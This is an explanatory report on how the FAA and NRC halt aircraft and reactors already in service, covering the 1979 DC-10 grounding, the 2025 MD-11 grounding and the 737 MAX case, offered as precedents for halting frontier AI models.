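# Aircraft groundings and nuclear shutdown orders as precedents for halting AI

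## How regulators stop what they have already licensed

Aircraft and nuclear reactors need government approval before they enter service, and the regulator that approved them can later order them to stop. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Both have stopped machines already in commercial use. The FAA grounded the DC-10 airliner in 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down in March 1979. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, political leaders in Germany and Japan also brought about reactor shutdowns.

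A *halt* is any stop to an operation already under way. A regulator, court or minister may order it, or the operator may stop voluntarily. A *grounding* is a halt to flights by every aircraft of one type, or by every aircraft sharing a suspect part.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies now run these models as services that other people rely on for their work. A government that comes to think one is dangerous therefore has to stop something already in use, whereas earlier it might have withheld permission. A June 2026 order on two AI models has made this a practical problem.

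### Why stopping is harder than refusing

An applicant for a reactor licence must persuade the NRC that the reactor is safe before it can run. The U.S. Supreme Court read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring this positive finding of safety in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Once the owner holds an operating licence, the regulator must find grounds to act, and the reactor keeps running while the regulator is unsure or delays.

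The legal test for revoking a licence is almost the same as the test for refusing one. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC may revoke a licence because of any condition that would have justified refusing the original application. But by the time a regulator considers revocation, airlines have sold seats on the aircraft and a grid depends on the reactor's output. Congress anticipated this problem for reactors. If "public convenience and necessity" require it, the NRC may take possession of a plant whose licence it has revoked, have it operated, and pay the owner just compensation.

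A license also gives the owner legal rights. The U.S. Code entitles the holder of an aviation certificate to know the reasons for a proposed suspension, to answer them, and to appeal. An appeal usually puts the order on hold. Anyone whose interest may be affected by the suspension of a reactor license can ask for a hearing.

Embarrassment can also make officials reluctant to order a halt, though no statute mentions it. A halt implies that the earlier approval was wrong or that something has changed since, and people will ask which. Axios, in *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), described that grounding as a retreat by the FAA, which had kept reaffirming the aircraft's safety while regulators in dozens of countries grounded it. A regulator can err by stopping something that was safe enough to continue (a *false halt*) or by failing to stop something it should have stopped (a *missed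 halt*). Its past assurances make a missed halt more likely.

### The FAA's instruments

The FAA's routine tool is the *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying aircraft in which it has found an unsafe condition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds that a product is in an unsafe condition and that the same condition is "likely to exist or develop" in others of the same design. A single badly maintained aircraft therefore does not meet the test unless others of its design are likely to have the same problem. The rule does not define "unsafe", which leaves much to the judgement of the FAA's engineers.

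Many directives require only an inspection. A directive becomes a grounding when it requires work before further flight, and the grounding lasts until the work is done, which can mean waiting for someone to invent a repair. An operator who ignores a directive breaks the law again with every flight. Owners may propose a different remedy if it gives an acceptable level of safety, and the FAA can let them fly an aircraft to a repair base. The agency can publish a proposal first or issue a final rule and ask for comments on it, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* guidance.

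The FAA can take the more fundamental step of suspending the *type certificate*, its approval of an aircraft design. Every aircraft built to that design depends on the certificate. The Administrator, who heads the FAA, may reinspect an aircraft at any time, and may suspend a certificate after deciding that "safety in air commerce or air transportation and the public interest" require it. The holder normally gets the reasons and a chance to reply before the suspension. It can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA and free to reject the FAA's findings of fact. The appeal puts the suspension on hold.

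If the FAA Administrator declares an emergency, the certificate holder loses its right to a hearing beforehand, and the suspension takes effect immediately, even during an appeal. The holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the NTSB has five days to rule. If it finds no emergency, the suspension is put on hold during the appeal. The NTSB must decide the full appeal within 60 days.

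In practice, the FAA Administrator has not had to know very much before suspending a certificate. The 1979 order suspending the DC-10's certificate, which the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) reprints, rested on a finding that the aircraft "may not meet" the certification standard.

The FAA also has a general emergency power that does not change an aircraft's certificate. The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* allows an Administrator who is "of the opinion" that an emergency requires immediate action to issue orders "with or without notice", but the Administrator must immediately begin a regular proceeding on the matter. The FAA used this power to issue *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which prohibited US airlines from flying these models anywhere and anyone from flying them in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could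 continue to the nearest planned landing.

The regulator's choice of instrument affects who can challenge it and where. A suspension applies to the manufacturer, which holds the certificate and can seek the five-day review at the NTSB. The 2019 prohibition applied to the operators, and the only review available was a petition to a federal court of appeals within 60 days. An emergency order is also poorly suited to setting out a repair programme, so a directive tends to replace it. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022), a directive requiring corrective action before further flight replaced the prohibition for the existing US fleet. That directive contained the main *return conditions*, meaning what an operator or manufacturer must change or show before a halted operation may resume.

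### The NRC's instruments

U.S. reactor regulation depends on a phrase in the U.S. Code, which requires licence applicants to supply whatever the NRC needs to find that a reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The statute does not define "adequate" numerically. In principles published by the American Nuclear Society, NRC commissioner William Ostendorff held that the agency has significant discretion in deciding whether a plant meets the standard, provided the matter concerns radiological hazards.

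Judge Mikva recalled in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989) that his court had struck down an NRC rule two years earlier because it allowed the agency to consider costs in setting the adequate-protection standard. The NRC then rewrote the rule to exclude costs wherever adequate protection or compliance with existing requirements is at stake. The agency considers costs only when it wants to require protection beyond that, and it must then show that the increase in protection is substantial and justifies the expense. Citing the price of replacement power therefore does little for a reactor owner facing a shutdown, who would do much better to argue that the plant still provides adequate protection despite the defect.

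The NRC acts on the standard by issuing orders. An *order to show cause* tells the licensee to explain why the NRC should not modify, suspend or revoke its licence. By itself it stops nothing. An *immediately effective order* binds at once, with the hearing held afterwards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* section, the procedure now runs as follows:

1. The NRC serves an order setting out the violation, or the "potentially hazardous conditions", and the action it proposes. It does not need to allege that anyone broke a rule.
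2. If it finds that public health, safety or interest so requires, or that a violation was wilful, it may make the order effective immediately.
3. The licensee normally has 20 days to answer under oath, and may demand a hearing.
4. The licensee may also ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must respond within five days.
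5. The presiding officer may not suspend the order in the meantime. Even a ruling in the licensee's favour has no effect until the commissioners have considered it.

The staff need "adequate evidence", which is a separate standard from adequate protection. In *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), the NRC compared it to the probable cause police need for an arrest. The staff must have reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a cautious person to think the action necessary. A sworn statement from a knowledgeable official could be enough, and the presiding officer was to resolve every inference in the staff's favour. A licensing board later described the standard as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence", in a decision quoted in the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). The licensee must first present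 evidence to challenge the order, but the staff bear the burden of persuasion.

The NRC is in a stronger position than the FAA. An outside board can overturn the FAA's claim of an emergency within days. At the NRC, the commissioners make the agency's final decision, and the reactor stays shut while they deliberate.

### What was different in 1979

Several of the cases date from 1979. At that time, regulators could already ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor immediately, but owners did not yet have a quick way to contest such an order.

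| Instrument | In 1979 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency suspension of an aircraft certificate | The suspension bound at once, and the NTSB had 60 days to decide the whole appeal | Since 2000 the holder can also obtain a ruling within five days on whether an emergency exists (U.S. Code) |
| General aviation emergency order | The 1958 Act called for orders that were "just and reasonable" and essential to air safety | Congress dropped those words as surplus when it recodified the law in 1994 (U.S. Code) |
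| NRC order | The NRC proceeded by order to show cause; it could give the order immediate effect, but no rule required a fast hearing | Since 1992 the licensee can challenge immediate effect at the outset, generally with a decision within 15 days (NRC) |
| Costs and adequate protection | The appeals court had not yet ruled on the question | The NRC may not weigh costs, after the ruling of 1987 and the rule of 1988 (NRC) |

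The show-cause order of 1979 also both asked for an explanation and imposed a restriction. *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*, a memorandum by NRC secretary Chilk, records the commissioners' unanimous decision to separate orders that can affect a licensee from demands for information, which would carry no right to a hearing. Airworthiness directives, by contrast, already worked much as they do now. According to the NTSB's accident report, the FAA sent urgent ones by telegraph in 1979 and required work before further flight.

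### Halts that do not come from the regulator

A court *injunction* is a judge's order to do or stop doing something. A judge acts only when somebody sues, has no inspectors, and relies on the evidence and legal arguments that the parties present. Regulators sometimes need the courts to enforce their orders. The FAA, for example, can sue in federal district court to enforce its orders.

A minister's *request* has no legal force, but operators may still comply because the same government may later decide on their licences or subsidies. A request appeals to ministers because it is fast, requiring no finding of fact. But an operator that complies has no order to appeal against, and there may be no agreed conditions for restarting the machine.

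Operators also stop voluntarily. Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding* recounts how Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its 737 MAX 8s after the 2019 crash and several other airlines followed. An airline that grounds its own planes can act within hours on evidence that would not meet a legal standard, and it can resume flying when it chooses unless a regulator has intervened.

### Visible failures, hidden hazards and five questions

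An *observable failure* is an accident or malfunction that has happened and that outsiders can see. For example, anyone could see that something was wrong when an engine tore away from a DC-10 taking off from Chicago on 25 May 1979 and the crash killed 273 people.

A *latent hazard* is a defect or weakness that has not yet caused harm and is known only from analysis, inspection or testing. In March 1979, the NRC gave the owners of five reactors 48 hours to shut them down because of a latent hazard found by calculation. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains that a computer program had combined earthquake loads in a way that could understate the stress on safety pipes.

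US law provides for halts on either ground. Whether regulators are equally willing to use both is a matter of record, and five questions put to each case make the record comparable:

1. **Trigger.** What set off the halt, and was it an observable failure or a latent hazard?
2. **Time taken.** How long passed between the first warning and the decision, and between the decision and the actual stop?
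3. **Proof.** What did the regulator know when it acted, and how sure was it?
4. **Pressure and industry response.** Who pressed for the halt or against it, and did the companies comply, litigate or stop before anyone ordered them to?
5. **Return conditions.** What did someone have to change or show before operation resumed, and who judged whether they had done it?

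## The 1979 grounding of the DC-10

On 25 May 1979, American Airlines Flight 191 was taking off from Chicago for Los Angeles when its left engine tore off, along with the pylon that held it under the wing. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left and crashed after 31 seconds in the air. Twelve days later the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, and US airlines could not fly the type again until 13 July.

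FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond issued the suspension without a settled explanation for the crash. The NTSB published one in December, five months after the DC-10 returned to service. It differed in one important respect from what Bond had believed in June.

### From the forklift to the stall

The trouble began with a repair that McDonnell Douglas had asked airlines to make, replacing bearings in the joints between pylon and wing. Its instructions were to remove the engine first and then the pylon. American's engineers decided instead to leave the engine attached, rest the whole assembly on a forklift and lower it in one piece. According to the NTSB, this saved about 200 working hours per aircraft and cut the number of lines, cables and wires to disconnect from 79 to 27.

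Handling the pylon with its engine attached made the load much harder to control. A pylon weighs under 1,900 pounds alone and nearly 13,500 with its engine, which also moves the centre of gravity from three feet to nine feet ahead of the forward joint. A McDonnell Douglas representative testified that the company "would not encourage this procedure" and that American Airlines' staff knew this. But McDonnell Douglas had no authority to forbid it, and American did not need the FAA's approval.

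Mechanics in Tulsa worked on Flight 191's aircraft on 29 and 30 March. They undid the rear joint before the front one, reversing the engineers' sequence, so the pylon could pivot about the front joint whenever the forklift sank a little. At the rear of the pylon is a plate called the aft bulkhead, which has a flange along its top edge. As the rear end swung up, the flange struck the wing fitting that the pylon hangs from. The flange cracked, and nobody noticed the damage.

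The NTSB tied the crack to this work because a crescent-shaped dent on the broken surface exactly matched the curve of the fitting. The two parts could have touched only with the joint's bolt removed. The original crack was about 10 inches long. Over the next eight weeks and 341 flying hours, metal fatigue helped lengthen it to about 13 inches, and on 25 May the bulkhead gave way.

An airliner can survive losing an engine. The Press's *U.S. grounds 30 faulty DC10s* (1979), a New Zealand newspaper report published a week after the crash, described two Boeing 707s that had landed after wing engines fell off. One had also lost 12 metres of wing.

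On the DC-10, however, the pylon cut hydraulic lines in the front of the wing as it came off. These lines worked the outboard slats, panels that extend from the wing's leading edge to give more lift at low speed. Only trapped hydraulic fluid held the slats out, so when it escaped, the airflow pushed them back in on the left side only. This raised the left wing's stall speed, below which a wing abruptly loses lift, from 124 knots to 159.

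The crew had no way of knowing this. They could not see the wing from the cockpit, and the loss of the engine's generator had cut power to the captain's instruments, the light that warns of mismatched slats, and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column before a stall. McDonnell Douglas offered a second stick shaker, for the first officer, as an option, but this aircraft did not have one.

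The first officer followed American's engine-failure procedure, which called for a climb at 153 knots. The aircraft had reached 172 knots, but it slowed as he held the prescribed nose-up attitude, and at 159 knots it began to roll. In simulator tests, every pilot who copied his control inputs lost control. Some others recovered by lowering the nose, but they already knew what had happened to Flight 191. The NTSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected its crew to do the same.

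### Design, maintenance and the warnings the FAA missed

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB traced the crash to "maintenance-induced damage" and listed the design's vulnerability and failures at the FAA among the contributing factors.

The evidence against the maintenance method was strong. Investigators found nine DC-10s with cracked flanges, and mechanics had used a forklift to support the engine and pylon together on all nine. The investigators found no fatigue damage to bulkheads that had not been through this procedure. The pylon also met the certification rules in force when the FAA approved it.

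The NTSB nonetheless had serious criticisms of McDonnell Douglas. It held that the company should have foreseen that airlines would remove pylons, and that it had left needlessly small clearances around the parts most likely to collide. The DC-10 also lacked the mechanical locks that other manufacturers fitted to keep slats extended after a hydraulic failure, and its stall warning did not have adequate backup.

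McDonnell Douglas had studied slat failures and engine failures, but not the effects of losing a whole pylon. It treated that event like the loss of a wing, as something the structure had to be strong enough to prevent. The NTSB rejected the comparison because an aircraft can fly after losing one engine but not after losing a wing. In the NTSB's account, bad maintenance caused the engine to come off, and the aircraft's design caused an otherwise survivable emergency to end in a crash.

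The FAA could have learned of the problem months earlier. Continental Airlines, which also used forklifts, cracked the same flange on one DC-10 in December 1978 and on another in February 1979. It repaired both and reported neither to the FAA. Manufacturers had to report certain defects, but the rule exempted damage caused by improper maintenance. McDonnell Douglas described the first case in a January 1979 circular to airlines, among items about a lightning strike and a flight attendant hurt in a galley lift. The American Airlines engineers responsible for pylon work never saw it.

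The FAA's principal inspector for American's Tulsa base learned of the forklift method on 30 May, five days after the crash. Two years earlier his office had asked American to send only the cover sheets of its engineering orders, without the technical detail.

On the day Flight 191 crashed, six other DC-10s were in service with cracked flanges. McDonnell Douglas's tests showed that even a six-inch crack would grow under ordinary flight loads. In the days after the crash, the FAA had to decide how many other aircraft had the same hidden hazard.

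### Twelve days

The FAA issued its first airworthiness directive on 28 May, three days after the crash. The directive required airlines to check the bulkhead flanges for cracks and to inspect or replace certain bolts. The FAA added further inspections the next day. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* says the aircraft were barely back in the air when the NTSB began to suspect the use of forklifts. Airlines had used them for the earlier bearing replacements, not during the post-crash inspections as Time believed.

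On 2 June an NTSB official telephoned the FAA to urge more inspections, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979). Two days later the FAA ordered airlines to reinspect certain DC-10s whose engines and pylons they had removed and refitted. Bond grounded only those planes on which mechanics had used the forklift method.

At each step, Bond grounded only the aircraft that seemed at risk under the current theory of the crash. This kept the disruption small, but it would work only if the theory was right and inspectors found the cracks.

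The Airline Passengers Association, a Texas company that sold flight insurance and baggage tags to travellers, brought two actions in federal court in Washington to have every DC-10 grounded until the aircraft's problems were solved. One judge deferred to the FAA. Judge Aubrey Robinson instead granted a decree grounding the aircraft, reasoning that passengers might suffer "irreparable damage" while "all the airlines lose is money." The FAA's lawyers asked him to delay the decree until they could show that the agency had acted prudently, and he postponed it until a hearing the next day.

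Bond was in London, on his way to the Paris Air Show. Before the lawyers reached him with news of the decree, his advisers told him that American's mechanics had found hairline cracks in the aft bulkheads of two more DC-10s. Inspectors had already cleared both aircraft. Worse, it seemed nobody had used a forklift on either. Bond flew back to Washington by Concorde and announced the grounding at a press conference. He said the latest cracks had moved him from a "high likelihood of no risk" to "a sufficient likelihood of risk" in the whole engine-and-pylon assembly.

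It is hard to say how much the decree contributed. Bond said the cracks changed his mind, and he did hear about them before the decree. But he also knew a judge was ready to ground the aircraft if he did not, and his own lawyers had just been defending the policy he then dropped.

The FAA's investigators later traced the cracks to the forklift procedure, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog entry based on the agency's own history. Bond was therefore wrong that cracks could appear without the forklift, the belief that had persuaded him to ground every DC-10. But he was right to stop trusting the inspections, which had passed two aircraft with cracked bulkheads.

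### What the order of 6 June did

The order that grounded the DC-10, as reprinted by the NTSB, was an "Emergency Order of Suspension" of Type Certificate A22WE. It took effect at once under the FAA's emergency powers and stated a condition for ending the suspension. Press accounts often misdescribe it. The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* reports that the FAA revoked the jet's "airworthiness certificate", but an airworthiness certificate covers only one particular aircraft. Aviation Week (1979) was closer with its headline "DC-10 Type Certificate Lifted".

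Bond had two reasons to doubt that the DC-10 met the certification standards. Airlines were still reporting cracks in pylon mountings, and an FAA audit of the original certification papers had preliminarily found that the pylon might not comply with the rule on metal fatigue.

Neither reason for the grounding proved that the design was defective, and by the end of the summer neither was still evidence of a defect. Maintenance had caused the cracks. The head of the FAA's aircraft engineering division later said that the review of the papers had found gaps in the data on file but no deficiency in the pylon's design. McDonnell Douglas held some of the missing data.

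The suspension was to last until the FAA could establish that the DC-10 met the certification criteria, which in effect put it back in the position of a new aircraft awaiting approval. Uncertainty about the cause, which until 6 June had been a reason to keep most of the fleet flying, was now a reason to keep the fleet on the ground.

On 7 June the FAA's chief counsel opened two formal investigations, one into airline maintenance and the other into McDonnell Douglas's certification work, and demanded documents from the airlines and the manufacturer. The agency also ordered pylon inspections on Boeing 747s, Lockheed L-1011s and Airbus A300s. Airlines had completed more than 70 percent of these inspections by 27 June, according to the FAA newsletter item *Widebodies Passing Inspections* (1979).

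### The manufacturer's protest and the cost

An FAA regional director handed the grounding order to McDonnell Douglas's president, John Brizendine, in his Los Angeles office at 3:48 a.m. Time reported that the company called the decision "extreme and unwarranted". It objected that the FAA had grounded every DC-10 although the defects had shown up only on the earlier, shorter-range series.

That argument was weaker than it sounded. The NTSB found the aft bulkheads of the different series to be essentially identical, and American had developed its forklift method in 1977 while working on four longer-range DC-10s for a foreign airline. Whether a flange cracked depended on how mechanics had handled it. The company could have made a better case by arguing that the FAA should ground only the aircraft whose engines and pylons mechanics had lifted as a single unit. But Bond had already tried that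 on 4 June, and information he received two days later indicated that it had failed.

Time magazine put the airlines' losses at about $5 million a day, which would come to about $185 million over 37 days. The order grounded 138 DC-10s in the United States, and 132 more stood idle abroad. The 41 airlines affected normally carried 60,000 passengers a day on DC-10s.

Much of the public pressure was for stronger action. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to re-examine the entire DC-10, and its president attacked the agency's "lethargy". The Press' *DC10 pylons 'the same'* (1979) reports that at a House subcommittee hearing the following week, the passengers' association said Bond should lose his job for taking so long. A Californian congressman named Burton said the FAA had learned of cracks in the engine-mounting pylon four years earlier and should have investigated then.

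The grounding was not clearly a false halt, although in hindsight the pylons on most of the fleet were safe enough. Six of the aircraft in service had cracked flanges, and a careful inspection of every pylon that had been removed in one piece would have caught them. But the post-crash inspections also unexpectedly found that McDonnell Douglas had delivered 31 aircraft with loose, failed or missing fasteners in their pylons. One of them, at United Airlines, had 26 bad fasteners and a cracked web, and the NTSB doubted that routine maintenance would have found the damage. The Chicago crash had also exposed the weak stall warning, which every DC-10 shared regardless of maintenance. Bond grounded the fleet over the pylon, but the stall warning was probably a stronger reason to ground every aircraft.

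### The ban on foreign aircraft

Almost every foreign airline voluntarily stopped flying its DC-10s. The exception, according to Time, was Viasa of Venezuela, which had five. Rather than rely on this cooperation, the FAA issued Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40 (SFAR 40), which prohibited anyone from operating a DC-10 in US airspace.

British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair challenged the regulation in the federal appeals court in Washington, and Alitalia joined them. The British government and Northwest Airlines filed briefs supporting them. Circuit Judge Robb wrote the court's opinion in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*, dated 2 September 1981.

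The airlines won. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban* summarised the ruling as finding that an international agreement let a country close its airspace when conditions on the ground made entry dangerous for all aircraft, but not turn away particular foreign aircraft because it doubted their airworthiness. The ban had been over for more than two years by then, so the ruling could not restore the airlines' lost flights, though it could limit what the FAA did in a later emergency.

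### Judge Fowler and the return to service

According to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Blow to DC10 hopes*, Judge William Fowler ruled for the airlines in July in a challenge to the suspension, and said he would lift the grounding in 48 hours unless the FAA appealed successfully. The newspaper mistakenly placed him on the US Supreme Court. He was an administrative law judge at the NTSB, so the FAA's lawyer, Jonathan Howe, said he would take the case to the full Board.

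Howe added that the ruling would not put the aircraft back in the air, because a separate order barred DC-10s from taking off or landing in the United States. He was evidently referring to SFAR 40. The newspaper dated that order to 7 June and Robb to 6 June. The NTSB's date of 26 June looks like a misprint. The regulation that kept foreign DC-10s out would therefore also have kept the domestic fleet grounded if the FAA lost its case, so an airline that wanted to fly had to defeat two orders in two different places.

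The FAA ended the dispute on 13 July, 37 days after the suspension, when Bond found that the DC-10 met the requirements for a type certificate. His investigators had concluded that forklift damage caused the engine loss and that the aircraft could safely return. The agency issued several directives that day, and airlines had to meet their initial requirements before further flight:

- **Pylons.** Mechanics had to inspect the pylon structure before the first flight and then repeat various checks at intervals from 100 to 3,000 flying hours, as well as after events such as hard landings or severe turbulence. They had to replace any damaged or repaired aft bulkhead.
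- **The forklift method.** Any aircraft whose engine and pylon went back on as a single assembly became unairworthy.
- **Slats.** Mechanics had to inspect the cables, pulleys and drive mechanisms, and replace the drive cables after set periods.
- **Stall warning.** Airlines had to fit a second computer or modify the existing one, so that the system took account of the slats on both wings.

None of the directives reprinted by the NTSB required a mechanical lock on the slats. The FAA also did not require a second stick shaker before the DC-10 flew again. It proposed that change on 30 July and gave airlines 1,500 flying hours to make it. The NTSB opened its public hearing on the crash the same day.

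Bond restored the certificate before the independent investigators had heard their witnesses, and his own agency set the conditions and decided whether the DC-10 had met them. American later paid a civil penalty of $500,000 for using the forklift procedure, and Continental paid $100,000, according to Get the Flick.

### The same failure in 2025

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, a cargo aircraft, lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft was an MD-11, which McDonnell Douglas had developed from the DC-10. *FAA Orders Grounding of MD-11 Planes After Kentucky Crash* (Brennan, Katz and FitzGerald, 2025) reports at least 14 deaths.

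This time the full halt took four days. UPS announced late on Friday 7 November that it was grounding its MD-11s, and the FAA grounded all MD-11s the next day. AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11* reported that the order also affected FedEx and Western Global.

On 14 November the FAA extended the halt to the DC-10 and the MD-10. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the agency judged all three models "subject to the same unsafe condition" because their engine-pylon structures were similar in design. It cited no cracks or other damage in any DC-10.

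In 2025 the FAA grounded every MD-11 at the outset, before it knew why the engine had come off. In the directive, it described the cause as under investigation and the order as an interim action, but still found that the ordinary test for a directive was met. In 1979 the agency had spent twelve days narrowing its orders to fit successive theories of the cause.

| | 1979 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From crash to halt of the whole type | 12 days | 4 days |
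| Legal instrument | Suspension of the type certificate, plus SFAR 40 | Emergency airworthiness directives |
| Aircraft covered | 138 DC-10s in US service, then all DC-10s in US airspace | 167 US-registered MD-11s, MD-10s and DC-10s |
| What the FAA held about the design | It might not meet certification standards | It probably shared an unsafe condition, cause unknown |
| Condition for flying again | The FAA had to find that the type met the standards | Each aircraft had to pass an inspection by an FAA-approved method |

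The directives were also less drastic, because they left the type certificate in place and did not involve accusing the manufacturer of a certification failure. In principle, an operator could return a single aircraft to service without waiting for a decision on the whole design. In practice, the directives contained no inspection procedure and required a method approved by an FAA manager, so the aircraft could not fly until one existed.

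Lower costs probably made the quick decision easier. These were mostly freighters, and the 14 November extension grounded very few working aircraft. ch-aviation, which tracks airline fleets, counted seven active DC-10s in the United States, four of them belonging to the firefighting company 10 Tanker. The FAA said it had no definitive data to estimate the cost of the inspections and repairs.

The halt had no fixed end date. McGarvey (2026), the congressman for Louisville, wrote to the FAA on 24 April, nearly six months after the crash, urging it to ground the MD-11 permanently. The FAA had not done so by then, and its November directives still allowed an MD-11 to return once it had passed an approved inspection and received any necessary repairs.

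## The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, and the FAA grounded the type only after the second crash. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The FAA grounded the type three days later, 135 days after the first crash.

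When the FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979, the agency was wrong about the cause of the crash. With the MAX, it knew roughly what had gone wrong within days of the first crash, but it let the plane keep flying because it judged that pilots could cope until Boeing changed the software. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Its tone is hostile to both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes their internal documents at length.

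### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX was a new version of the 737, an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected its handling when the nose was high. Captain Dan Carey, then president of the pilots' union at American Airlines, said Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older 737 so that airlines would not have to pay for much retraining. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without pilot input.

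MCAS responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. When a sensor reported an angle above a certain threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading was enough to start the following sequence:

1. The sensor reports a dangerously high angle although the aircraft is flying normally.
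2. If the pilots are flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moves the stabilizer to push the nose down, for up to 10 seconds at a time.
3. The pilots can stop and reverse this movement with the electric trim switches.
4. Five seconds after they release the switches, MCAS may start again, because the sensor is still sending the same false reading.
5. The cycle repeats until the pilots shut off the stabilizer's electric trim with two cutout switches.

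On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The false angle-of-attack reading could also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, so the crew had to pick out the stabilizer problem from several seemingly unrelated alarms. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 but did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the crash.

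Boeing had treated the pilots as the backup for MCAS, and its safety assessment allowed them four seconds to respond. But in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA.

Boeing's engineers came close to identifying the danger again in June 2016. One asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another recognised that the stabilizer could end up badly out of position if a pilot kept counteracting MCAS, but did not consider this a safety problem. In its certification work, Boeing rated repeated activation as no worse than a single activation. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their operating manual.

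### The emergency directive of November 2018

On 6 November, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, warning that a single bad reading could cause repeated nose-down movements and "possible impact with terrain". Pilots who noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, together with one of the listed warnings, had to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which ended with flipping the cutout switches.

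The directive changed the flight manual but not the aircraft. It required no training and did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had included the name in a draft, but the agency removed it. Stephen Dickson, who became Administrator after the grounding, later explained that using a name that wasn't in the pilots' documents might have confused them in an emergency. The FAA wanted them to recognise a runaway stabilizer and respond, without trying to diagnose the software.

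That reasoning is partly right, since the cutout switches did stop MCAS. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in how people work with machines, told the committee that an MCAS failure gave pilots very different cues from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. Pilots who did not know the system existed would take longer to work out which procedure they needed. She also thought the directive's list of warnings was too general to identify the fault.

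Airlines were asking Boeing for more information, and on 10 November the company sent them a technical description of MCAS. Within days, newspapers reported that pilots had been flying with a system nobody had told them about. At a recorded meeting on 27 November, officials of Carey's union, the Allied Pilots Association, confronted Boeing. One official said the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". Boeing's representatives replied that the procedure was the same whatever had moved the stabilizer, and that a software fix would take perhaps six weeks.

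### The estimate of fifteen more crashes

Within a week of that meeting, the FAA had calculated the risk of leaving MCAS unfixed. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, a standard way of estimating how many accidents and deaths a known defect will cause over the life of a fleet. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, the FAA completed the analysis on 3 December 2018.

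The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to carry out the directive. It also assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. From these assumptions, it estimated that there would be 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths.

Accounts differ on how long a period the FAA's forecast of 15 more fatal crashes covered. The House committee spread the crashes over 30 years, or about one every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gave the fleet's expected life as about 45 years, or one crash every three years. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) says the forecast described what would have happened "without the agency's intervention", but the committee said it already took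 account of the November directive. The committee is probably right, because the one-in-100 figure was the share of crews expected to fail even with the directive in force.

That figure was also the weakest part of the calculation. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to react successfully within 10 seconds. Boeing's test pilot had failed to do that in a simulator, although the FAA apparently did not know this. If the forecast rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, a failure rate of one in 10 would have raised it from 15 crashes to about 150.

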